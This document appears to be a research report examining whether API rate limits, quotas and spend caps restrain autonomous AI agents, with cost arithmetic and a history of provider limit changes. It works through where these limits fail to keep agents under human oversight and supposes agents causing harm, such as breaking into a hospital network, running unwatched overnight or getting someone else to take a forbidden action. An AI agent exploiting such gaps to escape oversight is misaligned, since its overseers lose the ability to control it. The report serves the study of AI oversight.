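# Rate limits, usage quotas and compute budgets as restraints on autonomous AI use

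## What the limits are and why they might restrain agents

Companies that sell access to large language models cap how much each customer may use them. A developer whose program sends too many requests in a minute gets an error instead of an answer. A subscriber who uses up a week's allowance early has to wait until the next week. A firm that reaches its monthly spending cap loses access until the month ends or somebody raises the cap.

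Caps that providers wrote to ration their computers might also restrain AI agents. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets the model's output drive actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with no person prompting it between calls. An agent can run for a long time, and one customer can start many at once. Because every call counts against some allowance, a cap might slow agents, limit their number, or lead a person to check what they are doing, though it might also do none of these.

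Most limits count tokens. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Providers normally charge by the token when a program calls a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Their limits apply to an account, which may be one person's subscription or a whole organisation's API access.

### How an agent uses tokens

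A language model keeps nothing from earlier calls, so at each step the agent program sends it the instructions, the task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns a short piece of text, often a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool request.

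Coding agents read far more text than they write. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers, themselves included, used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Across some 357,000 model calls, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of history, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. An average session had about 74 steps triggered by tool results and 9 triggered by user messages, so most steps ran without anyone typing.

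Because each step resends the record of earlier ones, total input grows faster than the number of steps. If the record starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *n* steps send *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With a starting record of 20,000 tokens and growth of 1,750 a step, close to the average that Zhu and colleagues measured, a hundred steps send about 10.7 million tokens and two hundred send about 38.8 million. Agent programs slow this growth by replacing the record with a summary when it nears the most text the model can take in. This limits the size of each call, but *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of this kind of compression, points out that it does not cap the total for a run.

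Small mishaps can use a lot of tokens under these conditions. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting what agents consume, describes an agent that had to answer a question about a long document. It had the answer after one call, but its attempt to save a file failed because the file already existed. Resolving the error brought the run to six calls, each of which sent the document at roughly 130,000 tokens. Of the 787,465 tokens the run used, 99.7% were input.

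Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. Agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. The most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' advance predictions of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were too low for every model. An allowance set before an agent starts work is therefore based on a poor estimate of what it will use.

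### Prompt caching

Re-reading the same text at full price would make long runs very costly, so providers offer prompt caching. For each call, the provider's servers do a lot of computation on the input before the model writes anything. With caching, the servers store the result. If the next call begins with exactly the same text, they load that result and compute only what is new.

The discount is 90% at the prices Zhu and colleagues used for Anthropic's Opus models, where a million tokens cost $5.00 as fresh input, $0.50 as cached input and $25.00 as output. The median step above costs about 7 cents, including 6 cents for re-reading history. Without a cache, it would cost about 60 cents. Across all the logs, 95.7% of input came from the cache, and these tokens still made up 59.5% of the bill because there were so many of them. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a test over 500 agent sessions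 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, caching cut costs by 41% to 80%.

Servers discard a cached record after a short idle period, often before a person has finished reading and thinking. Zhu and colleagues found that 84% of input came from the cache when a user's message started the step, compared with 97.5% when a tool result did. The discount is therefore largest for agents that nobody interrupts, which are the ones that most need restraint.

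Caching can also loosen a rate limit directly. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* page for API customers, input read from the cache does not count towards the cap on input tokens per minute in most ordinary use. At the 95.7% cache rate that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an agent could send about 23 input tokens for each one that counted. Cached tokens still cost money, so they count towards a spending cap.

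 The exemption belongs to Anthropic's default limits, and Anthropic notes that other providers may count cached and fresh tokens alike.

### Four kinds of limit

| Kind | What it caps | Who sets it | What ends a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | Provider; customers can set lower ones for parts of their organisation | Usually seconds of waiting |
| Quota | Total use over a longer window, such as five hours or a week | Provider | The end of the window, or a bigger plan |
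| Spend limit | Money charged to an account, usually per month | Provider and customer, separately | The next month, or a higher limit |
| Run budget | Tokens, money or time for one agent or task | The developer who builds or runs the agent | The developer's decision |

Both providers and customers can set spend limits. Anthropic gives most organisations a monthly cap that depends on their standing with the company, and lets them set a lower one for the whole organisation or for a single workspace, a subdivision of the account. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits* page for API customers, the company also approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation, separate from any spend limit the customer sets. A run budget is normally part of the agent program itself, so it works only if the developer included it and wrote it correctly.

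Several limits apply to an account at once, and the one it reaches first, called the binding limit, determines how much it can do. In OpenAI's example, an account is allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each use up the request limit and leave nearly all of the token allowance unused.

### How a token bucket slows an agent

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket, a method network engineers use to control data traffic. It works like a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each of these tokens is a permit to send data, and for a language model it can stand for a token of text or for a request. Each call takes out the tokens it needs, and the server refuses the call if the bucket holds too few.

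Suppose a provider limits an account to 60,000 tokens a minute, using a bucket that holds 60,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second. The bucket is full, and an agent makes five calls in the same second, each counting 12,000 tokens. All five go through and empty the bucket. A sixth call gets HTTP error 429, the standard code for "too many requests", with a retry-after header that gives the number of seconds to wait, here 12. The agent program waits, tries again and succeeds. From then on it can make one such call every 12 seconds.

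Over any period of *T* seconds, a bucket of capacity *C* with refill rate *r* lets through at most *C* + *rT* tokens. With a capacity of 60,000 tokens and a refill rate of 1,000 a second, the maximum is 120,000 in the first minute, double the nominal limit. Over a day it is 86.46 million, and the initial burst hardly matters. To limit bursts, a provider can use a smaller bucket. Anthropic says that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

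An agent can carry on after a refused call without anyone intervening. OpenAI's software development kits retry refused calls automatically, depending on their settings. When a refusal doesn't specify a waiting time, OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting briefly, then longer after each failure, with a small random delay so that many programs don't all retry at once. Retrying constantly doesn't help, because failed requests also count towards the limit. The agent in the example can no longer make its calls in a burst, but it still makes 7,200 a day.

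When an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly spend limit, its calls also fail with error 429, but without a retry-after header, and every retry fails until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. A program that checks only the error code will mistake this for a rate limit and may keep retrying for weeks. OpenAI tells developers not to retry quota and billing errors, because the customer has to act to resolve them. The stop is abrupt and may leave an agent's job half done, with some files changed and others not.

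### Three claims and a counter-claim

The case for restraining agents with usage limits rests on three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One reason limits might restrain agents is that they cap harm per unit of time. An agent built on a provider's model acts through model calls, which use tokens, so a ceiling on tokens per hour is a rough ceiling on actions per hour. Capping actions limits harm only when the damage builds up with volume, as with spam, the probing of thousands of servers or a runaway bill. In those cases, a slower agent also gives people more time to notice. A cap does not prevent damage done by a single action, and a command that deletes a company's database takes fewer tokens than the median step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, which produced 214.

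Limits might also cap the number of agents. If an account may use *L* tokens an hour and an agent at full speed needs *u*, then at most *L*/*u* agents can run at full speed. But a customer can run ten times as many agents at a tenth of the pace, so the limit strictly caps the amount of agent work. Caching and cheaper models can also reduce *u*, and because *L* applies to a single account, a second account adds a second allowance. OpenAI can also refuse calls when traffic grows too fast, even within its other limits, and it advises customers above a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half.

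The third claim, that limits force an agent to return to a human who must renew them, has the clearest precedent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, suggests that those who deploy agents could make them "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them. This is meant to prevent accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. According to the paper, the model's developer, the company deploying the agent or the user could each impose such limits, though doing so would make the agent somewhat less useful.

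Usage limits match this proposal only in part. A rate limit works without human involvement. A weekly quota or monthly spend limit stops the agent, but the allowance resets on a set date whether or not anyone has looked at what the agent did. A run budget that only a person can extend comes closest, but the person may extend it without looking. Shavit and colleagues list as an open question how to keep human approval of agents' actions from becoming a "rubber stamp". They also expect hard-coded restrictions to become less effective as agents grow more capable, because an agent could get someone else to take the forbidden action.

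*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, offers an older and more ambitious version of the idea. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, in contrast to an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler argued that competition, rather than an imposed cap, would restrain these systems. Pressure to cut costs would make them drop any activity irrelevant to their task, and their components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". His argument requires that pressure to be strong, and in today's agents it looks weak. Bai and colleagues found that the costlier runs on a problem involved more repeated viewing and editing of the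 same files. One model, Kimi K2, used about two million more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose hard legal limits on a system's agency rather than on the tokens or money it uses. They would measure agency inside the model, as how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals, and ban systems above a set level. They have not yet tested the method.

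One objection to all three claims is that usage limits are tools for billing and managing capacity, and restrain agents only by accident, if at all. The providers do list misuse among their reasons for setting limits, along with fair sharing and managing load, but OpenAI's example of misuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which harms the provider and its other customers. A token bucket counts tokens regardless of their use, so an agent that breaks into a hospital's network uses up its allowance in the same way as one that summarises the hospital's reports. Both companies also raise an organisation's limits as it builds up a history of use or payment, so the customers best able to run thousands of agents get the loosest limits.

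A company's reasons for setting a limit do not determine its effects. If the counter-claim is right, we would expect most damage by agents to occur well within their allowances, and heavy users to get around the caps easily. If any of the three claims is right, we would expect some incidents to have ended because an allowance ran out, and agents with small allowances to get less done than agents with large ones.

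## How many agents fit under a published limit

Usage limits restrain agents only if customers reach them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough figures to estimate when that would happen, at least for customers on standard terms. The estimate depends on how many agents can run at once and how long the monthly spending allowance lasts.

### The formula

Suppose an account may use *R* requests, *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens a minute, and one agent at full speed uses *r*, *i* and *o*. The number of agents that can run at once is

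*N* = the smallest of *R*/*r*, *I*/*i* and *O*/*o*.

The limit with the smallest fraction is the binding one, and raising the other two does not make room for more agents. *i* includes only tokens that count towards the limit, so for Anthropic's models it normally excludes text read from the cache.

If an account can spend *S* dollars a month and an agent costs *c* dollars an hour, the monthly budget covers *S*/*c* agent-hours. A customer can use 100 agent-hours by running one agent for 100 hours or 100 agents for one hour. With *N* agents running continuously, the budget lasts *S*/(*cN*) hours. The rate limit caps how much gets done on jobs shorter than that, and the spend limit caps how much gets done on longer ones.

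### Current limits and prices

Anthropic's standard API tiers are Start, Build and Scale, from lowest to highest. OpenAI's paid tiers are Build, Launch and Grow, so "Build" is Anthropic's middle tier but OpenAI's lowest paid tier. Older copies of OpenAI's guide number the paid tiers from 1 to 5, but the current guide and OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, both use the three names and give the same limits.

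The table covers Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday work.

| Model and tier | Requests a minute | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
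| Claude Opus 5.5, Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 in a single token limit | – | $500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 in a single token limit | – | $5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 in a single token limit | – | $200,000 |

These limits are recent. Shrivastava's *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal* reports that Anthropic's Tier 1 allowed 30,000 Opus input tokens a minute until May 2026. That is enough for one agent of the kind described below.

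Prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's model page, in dollars per million tokens. A cache write is the charge for adding new text to the cache.

| Model | Fresh input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, calls up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
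| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1 | $50 |

For most models, a cache read costs a tenth of the input price. It costs a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2, a more expensive Anthropic model for long and difficult projects. Writing to Anthropic's cache costs 1.25 times the input price if the text is kept for five minutes and twice the input price if it is kept for an hour.

### A worked example

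Suppose an agent calls the model six times a minute. Each call sends 60,000 input tokens, 57,000 of them from the cache, and returns 500 output tokens. Only the 3,000 new tokens in each call count towards the input limit, so each minute the agent uses 18,000 tokens of that limit and receives 3,000 output tokens.

On Opus 5.5 at the Start tier, the request limit would allow 666 agents (4,000/6), the output limit 133 and the input limit 111, so 111 agents can run at once. The same calculation gives 277 at Build and 555 at Scale.

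In an hour, this agent makes 360 calls. It reads 20.52 million tokens from the cache for $4.10, writes 1.08 million new ones to it for $5.40 and produces 180,000 output tokens for $3.60, a total of $13.10.

| Tier | Agents at once | Agent-hours the monthly cap pays for | Agents it keeps running all month | How long the money lasts with the most agents running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 111 | 38 | fewer than 1 | 21 minutes |
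| Build | 277 | 76 | fewer than 1 | 17 minutes |
| Scale | 555 | 15,263 | 21 | 27.5 hours |

The rate limit allows many more agents than the monthly spend limit can pay for. At Start, a customer can run 111 agents at once, but they reach the spend limit in 21 minutes. A single agent started at 6 p.m. on a Friday reaches it by about 8 a.m. on Sunday. At Scale, the spend limit pays for 21 agents running around the clock for 30 days, about 4% of the number the rate limit allows.

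The published rate limit therefore caps the number of agents only for jobs that finish within a day or so. For longer jobs, the spend limit is the tighter cap, and it is low enough that a small customer can't keep even one agent of this kind running all month.

A burst can still get a lot done. The 38 agent-hours at Start amount to about 13,700 model calls, the same number as in 165 average sessions in the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues. Running more agents at a slower pace doesn't change that figure.

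The burst can also be larger than the table shows, because Anthropic sets separate rate limits for most models or groups of older models. At Start, a customer who ran the example's agent on every model with a published limit could have 942 running at once. The monthly cap covers all of them together, so they would reach it even sooner. Fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as fast and doubles the price of Opus 5.5, also has its own rate limit.

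### How far the answer moves

All of these numbers depend on the example agent. The table below changes one thing at a time, and its last column shows how many agents the highest tier can keep running for a 30-day month under both limits.

| Case | Agents at once, lowest tier | Agents at once, highest tier | Cost of an agent-hour | Agents all month, highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, the example | 111 | 555 | $13.10 | 21 |
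| Opus 5.5, nothing cached | 5 | 27 | $90.00 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5, average logged call | 50 | about 250 | about $26 | 10 |
| Opus 5.5, light session | 1,600 | 8,000 | $0.43 | 649 |
| Haiku 5.5, the example | 111 | 555 | $0.43 | 555 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cached text counts | 2 | 110 | $43.02 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cached text does not count | 47 | 1,904 | $43.02 | 6 |

An agent that never reads its earlier text from the cache sends 360,000 tokens a minute that count toward the input limit, 20 times as many as in the example. That cuts the number of agents from 111 to 5 and raises the hourly cost almost sevenfold. If 97% of the input came from the cache instead of 95%, the input limit would allow 185 agents at Start, but the output limit would allow only 133.

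The totals that Zhu and colleagues published work out to an average of about 154,000 input tokens per call in their logs, 95.7% of them from the cache, and 524 output tokens. An agent that makes six such calls a minute costs twice as much as the one in the example. The typical pace is hard to know, though, because tools can take seconds or minutes to run, and a slower agent costs less per hour.

**A light agent.** Anthropic's *Pricing* page also gives the cost of a one-hour coding session on Managed Agents, a service that runs the agent program for the customer. The session uses Opus 5.5, with 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output tokens. It costs 42.8 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If those tokens counted against the ordinary limits, 1,600 such agents could run at once at Start before reaching the output limit. They should not reach the request limit first,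 because 50,000 input tokens leave room for only a few calls an hour. The service has its own limit of 300 requests a minute for creating things such as sessions, so starting 8,000 sessions would take nearly half an hour.

The session in Anthropic's example looks unusually light. An average session in the logs of Zhu and colleagues had about 83 calls of 154,000 input tokens each, or 12.8 million in total, about 250 times as many. A customer who plans with Anthropic's figure could reach a spend cap much sooner than expected.

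Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small model for high-volume work such as sorting and extracting text, and it has the same rate limits as Opus 5.5. With the example's token counts, each agent costs 43 cents an hour, about a thirtieth as much as with Opus 5.5. At Scale, the monthly spending cap would cover 645 agents running around the clock, but the rate limit allows only 555, which would cost about $172,000 a month. This is the only case in the table where the rate limit is the tighter constraint on a month-long run.

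Even that depends on keeping calls short. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any call above 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts towards the threshold. At the higher price, the cap would cover about 129 agents at the same token use. The average logged call was longer than 100,000 tokens, so a long coding job could easily exceed the threshold.

The result is the opposite for very short calls. A program that sends 500 fresh input tokens and receives 100 back per call, enough for a brief message, can make 4,000 calls a minute at Start on either model, which uses up all three rate limits at once. The $500 cap pays for 125,000 of these calls on Opus 5.5 and five million on Haiku 5.5, which would take about 21 hours. The lowest standard tier therefore allows a very high volume of messages, even though caps on harm per unit of time were supposed to work best against high-volume harms such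 as spam. The model's refusals and the provider's monitoring might stop a spammer earlier, but the usage limits would not.

### Do cached tokens count at OpenAI?

For GPT-6 Astra, how many agents can run at once depends mostly on whether text read from the cache counts towards the token limit. If it does, the example's agent uses 363,000 tokens a minute, and 2 agents fit at Build, 11 at Launch and 110 at Grow. If it doesn't, the agent uses 21,000 tokens a minute, about a seventeenth as many, and 47, 190 and 1,904 agents fit.

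The evidence favours counting cached text towards the limit. OpenAI says each call counts as the larger of its length, estimated from its characters, and the maximum output the developer has allowed. An estimate from characters would include cached text. An older copy of OpenAI's guide *Prompt caching* said that cached prompts count because "caching does not affect rate limits". OpenAI may have changed the rule since then, so the lower row for Astra in the table is possible, though not likely.

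Because the larger of the two numbers counts, a developer who leaves the maximum at 128,000 tokens, the most Astra can return in one call, has every call counted as 128,000 tokens, even if the answer is only 500 tokens long. Only one of the example's agents would then fit at Build, and 52 at Grow. Anthropic, by contrast, counts only the output tokens the model actually produces.

The monthly cap covers the same amount of work whether or not cached text counts toward the rate limit. An agent-hour on Astra costs $43.02, so the $200,000 Grow allowance covers about 4,650 of them, enough to run 6 agents all month. If cached text counts, the 110 agents that fit under the rate limit would use up the allowance in 42 hours. If it doesn't, 1,904 agents fit, and they would use it up in under two and a half hours. At the growth rate OpenAI recommends, going from one million input tokens a minute to the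 roughly 40 million that 110 agents send would take about two and a quarter hours.

OpenAI charges a twentieth of the input price for cache reads on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If its other prices matched GPT-6 Astra's, an agent-hour would cost about $33 and the Grow cap would cover 8 agents all month.

### When the lower caps don't bind

If upgrades take effect promptly, OpenAI's two lower monthly caps, $500 for Build and $5,000 for Launch, would not limit a customer who pays in advance. OpenAI moves customers up automatically according to the total credit they have ever bought, to Launch at $100 and to Grow at $500. A customer who has bought enough credit to use $500 in a month therefore already qualifies for Grow, and the first monthly cap that could limit them is $200,000.

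The example's agent on Astra would use up $500 in less than 12 hours, so an organisation could qualify for the highest standard tier after a single day's work by one agent. In practice, small customers have to stop when their credit runs out. That is closer to the idea of an agent returning to a human for renewal, since somebody has to decide to buy more, though perhaps without checking the agent's work.

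Anthropic publishes no spending threshold for moving up a tier, and customers can also ask for a higher one. A new organisation may begin in an Evaluation tier with limits below the published ones, which Anthropic says helps prevent fraud and abuse. Moving up a tier raises the monthly cap immediately, so the Start customer whose 111 agents stopped after 21 minutes may not have to wait for the next month. But Build's cap is only $500 higher, which the same 111 agents would use up in another 21 minutes. The increase from Build to Scale is much larger, from $1,000 to $200,000.

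### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations all leave out the largest customers, and outsiders cannot work out how many agents those customers could run. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spend cap, and its account team arranges the limits with each customer. OpenAI offers large customers its Scale Tier and Reserved Tier, which provide more predictable capacity.

TechRadar describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 the task of designing a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days. With the example's token counts, an agent-hour on Fable 5.2 costs about $22, so the Scale tier's $200,000 cap would pay for 47 agents running continuously for eight days, although its rate limit for that model would allow 222 at once. TechRadar gives no figure for how many of the 1,000 ran at the same time,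 so they may have worked in shifts, and many may have used far fewer tokens than the example's agent. If all 1,000 had run at the example's pace for the full eight days, they would have cost about $4.2 million at list prices.

Even for customers on standard terms, the published figures are upper bounds. Anthropic describes its limits as the most a customer may use and does not guarantee that capacity. It can also refuse calls when an organisation's traffic rises sharply, but does not state the threshold. In *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, OpenAI advises customers to check the limits shown for their own organisation, because monthly allowances vary by account.

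Amazon and Google also sell Claude models on cloud platforms that they run and bill for themselves, so Anthropic's monthly cap presumably doesn't count what an organisation spends there. An organisation that buys from two of these three companies would have more room than the table shows.

According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones. An agent that moves to a newer model may therefore use up its allowance faster while doing the same work. This effect is small next to the 30-fold differences that Bai and colleagues found between runs of the same task, which an average agent-hour does not reflect.

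## How providers have set and changed their limits

The limits in these calculations date from late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their terms several times since 2024, mostly to allow more use. The timing of each change and the company's stated reason for it help show whether providers wanted to restrain agents or ration scarce computing capacity.

### The reasons providers give

OpenAI and Anthropic both give misuse, load and fair sharing as reasons for their API limits, and Anthropic also lists accidental overspending. None of these reasons concerns what an agent might do during a long unsupervised run.

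OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to be careful about offering their users programmatic access, bulk processing or automated posting to social media, and to consider enabling these features only for trusted customers. To prevent automated, high-volume misuse, it also advises them to limit each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and suggests a hard stop or a manual review for users who exceed the limit.

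OpenAI leaves it to developers to review heavy users manually before allowing them more use. Its own limits apply to organisations and projects, so a thousand people using an app and one person running a thousand agents through it can produce the same token count, and only the developer is well placed to tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI's rule on how fast traffic may grow could also slow a sudden increase in the number of agents. However, OpenAI presents the rule alongside advice on overloaded servers and says the threshold varies with the model and traffic conditions.

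### API limits since 2024

In about 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model, a customer who had deposited $5 could spend up to $100 a month. The highest standard tier allowed $5,000 a month. It required $400 in deposits and a wait of at least 14 days after the first purchase, so new customers on standard terms could not get the highest limits immediately by paying more.

Anthropic also capped tokens per day at the time. One set of limits, apparently for the free tier, allowed 300,000 tokens, which an average agent in Zhu and colleagues' logs would have reached on its second call.

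By October 2025, Anthropic had dropped the waiting periods and no longer listed a daily cap, but it still required deposits and had not changed the monthly caps. The larger changes came in 2026.

| Anthropic's standard API terms | About 2024 | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap, lowest paid tier | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Monthly cap, highest tier | $5,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
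| Requirement for the highest tier | $400 in deposits and 14 days | $400 in deposits | Usage history and account standing |
| Opus input tokens a minute, lowest paid tier | – | 30,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Opus input tokens a minute, highest tier | – | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The lowest standard tier now has the same per-minute limits for Opus 5.5 as the highest tier had for Opus models in October 2025. The lowest tier's input allowance per minute rose 67-fold, while its monthly cap rose fivefold.

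This leaves people much less time to notice a problem. In October 2025, the lowest paid tier had room for only one of the example agents. At Opus 5.5's prices, the tier's $100 cap would have paid for about seven and a half hours of that agent's work. The agents that fit within the tier now can reach their cap in 21 minutes.

The Evaluation tier gives new organisations low starting limits, which brings back part of what the waiting period did. The limits rise automatically as an organisation builds up a history of use. Anthropic justifies the tier as a guard against fraud and abuse, so it has the clearest link to risk of all the company's API limits, but it addresses the risk from who holds the account rather than from what their agents do. A long-standing customer whose agents misbehave still has high limits, and a new customer's limits can rise without anyone inspecting its agents.

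OpenAI has loosened its terms too. In September 2026, it still capped customers who had paid $5 at $100 a month, and required $1,000 in payments before anyone could spend $200,000. The current tiers raise the first cap to $500 and lower the payment required for the highest cap to $500.

### Weekly limits for subscribers

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance. In July 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* described one that reset every five hours, a period the company called a session. A week contains 33 full sessions. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, needs about ten, but an unattended agent can use them all.

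Later that month, Anthropic announced two weekly limits that would take effect on 28 August alongside the existing five-hour limit. One covered all use and the other only Claude Opus 4, then its most powerful model. According to KnowTechie's *Anthropic rolls out weekly limits for Claude users*, the company wanted to stop a small group of users from running Claude Code around the clock, and to crack down on people who shared accounts or resold access. Claude Code had been having frequent outages. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of users.

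KnowTechie also gives the weekly hours of use that Anthropic told subscribers to expect. The last column of this table shows the Sonnet hours divided by the 168 hours in a week.

| Plan | Sonnet 4 hours a week | Opus 4 hours a week | Sonnet agents running all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 a month | 40–80 | – | 0.2–0.5 |
| Max, $100 a month | 140–280 | 15–35 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Max, $200 a month | 240–480 | 24–40 | 1.4–2.9 |

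The limits are roughly in agent-hours. Anthropic's email to customers, which a user posted on the forum Hacker News under the title *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, warned that people running several copies of Claude Code in parallel would reach the limits sooner. A $200 subscriber could therefore keep one or two agents running day and night on the mid-level model, but could use Opus 4 for less than a quarter of the week. Anthropic sold the $200 plan as offering 20 times the usage of Pro, but KnowTechie pointed out that it came with only about six times the hours.

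Of the changes that took effect, Anthropic's weekly cap best supports the view that providers limit autonomous use on purpose. Anthropic named non-stop running as the problem, and a weekly cap separates an unattended agent from a person at a keyboard better than a five-hour cap does. But Max subscribers who reached the limit could buy more usage, which would be an odd exception if Anthropic thought continuous running was dangerous. The same email said the company was "committed to supporting long-running use cases through other options in the future".

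### Shortage and new capacity in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour session allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* quotes the company's statement that the purpose was "to manage growing demand". Weekly limits stayed the same. Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would reach session limits they would not have reached before, and advised running token-intensive background jobs outside peak hours.

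For many users, that would mean running agents in the evening, overnight or at the weekend, when they are less likely to be watching them. The advice makes sense for spreading load, but a company using its limits to keep agents under supervision would have advised the opposite.

The peak-hour rule lasted until 6 May, when Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. The deal gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits this and other recent deals with allowing it to immediately double Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, end the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max, and raise the API rate limits for Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) attributes the earlier "aggressive rate caps" to Anthropic's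 struggle to meet developers' needs.

A higher five-hour limit lets agents work faster, but it does not let a subscriber who already reaches the weekly limit do more in a week. On 13 May, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% for a limited time. It extended the offer to 19 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It later extended the offer again to 31 August. Anthropic also doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Cowork, another of its products, from 5 June to 5 August, according to its *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

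Anthropic made a smaller increase permanent. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported that the new limits would apply from 14 September. If Anthropic calculated both increases from the same starting point, the new limits were a quarter higher than before May but a sixth lower than during the promotion.

Anthropic's newest and most expensive models were the main exception to this loosening. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use only half of their allowance on Claude Fable 5, while Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, Anthropic had first planned to remove the model from subscriptions, and acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage.

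Anthropic attributed the tighter limit on Fable 5, its most capable model, to demand. The limit could look like a safety measure, but anyone willing to pay API prices could keep using the model. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic probably kept Fable 5 in subscriptions because of competition from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well and cost two thirds less. If so, competition on price can lead a provider to loosen its limits, just as new data centres can.

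### A separate allowance for agents

Subscribers can also use Claude through software, without typing prompts themselves. The Claude Agent SDK is a kit for building agents, and the command `claude -p` runs Claude Code from a script. Third-party programs such as Conductor and OpenClaw, an agent that attracted a lot of interest in early 2026, used the SDK to run on people's subscriptions.

The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that heavy use of OpenClaw and similar tools disrupted Anthropic's flat-rate pricing, and that the company first responded by restricting them. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic also generally prohibits third-party developers from routing their users' requests through Free, Pro or Max accounts, and tells those who build products to use the API.

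A flat fee makes this kind of use very cheap. A $200 subscriber who used Sonnet 4 for 240 hours every week, the lower end of what Anthropic said to expect in 2025, paid about 19 cents an hour. At API prices on Opus 5.5, even Anthropic's light example session costs more than twice as much, and the agent in the worked example costs nearly 70 times as much. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows why a subscriber running a script nonstop could cost Anthropic far more than the monthly fee.

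In May 2026, Anthropic announced that use through the Agent SDK, claude -p, third-party apps and automated jobs on GitHub would stop drawing on subscription limits from 15 June. Subscribers would instead get a monthly credit for such use, $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, with use charged at API prices. Once the credit ran out, requests would fail unless the subscriber had turned on extra billing, which was off by default, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic Ends Subscription Subsidy for Agents June 15* (2026).

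This plan came closer than any other change to limiting autonomy itself, because it separated calls made by a person from calls made by a program. The limit would also have been tight, since $200 pays for about 15 hours a month of the agent in the worked example, even at the later, lower prices of Opus 5.5. Tech Times attributed the plan to cost, because agents use more computing power than flat-rate subscriptions were designed to support.

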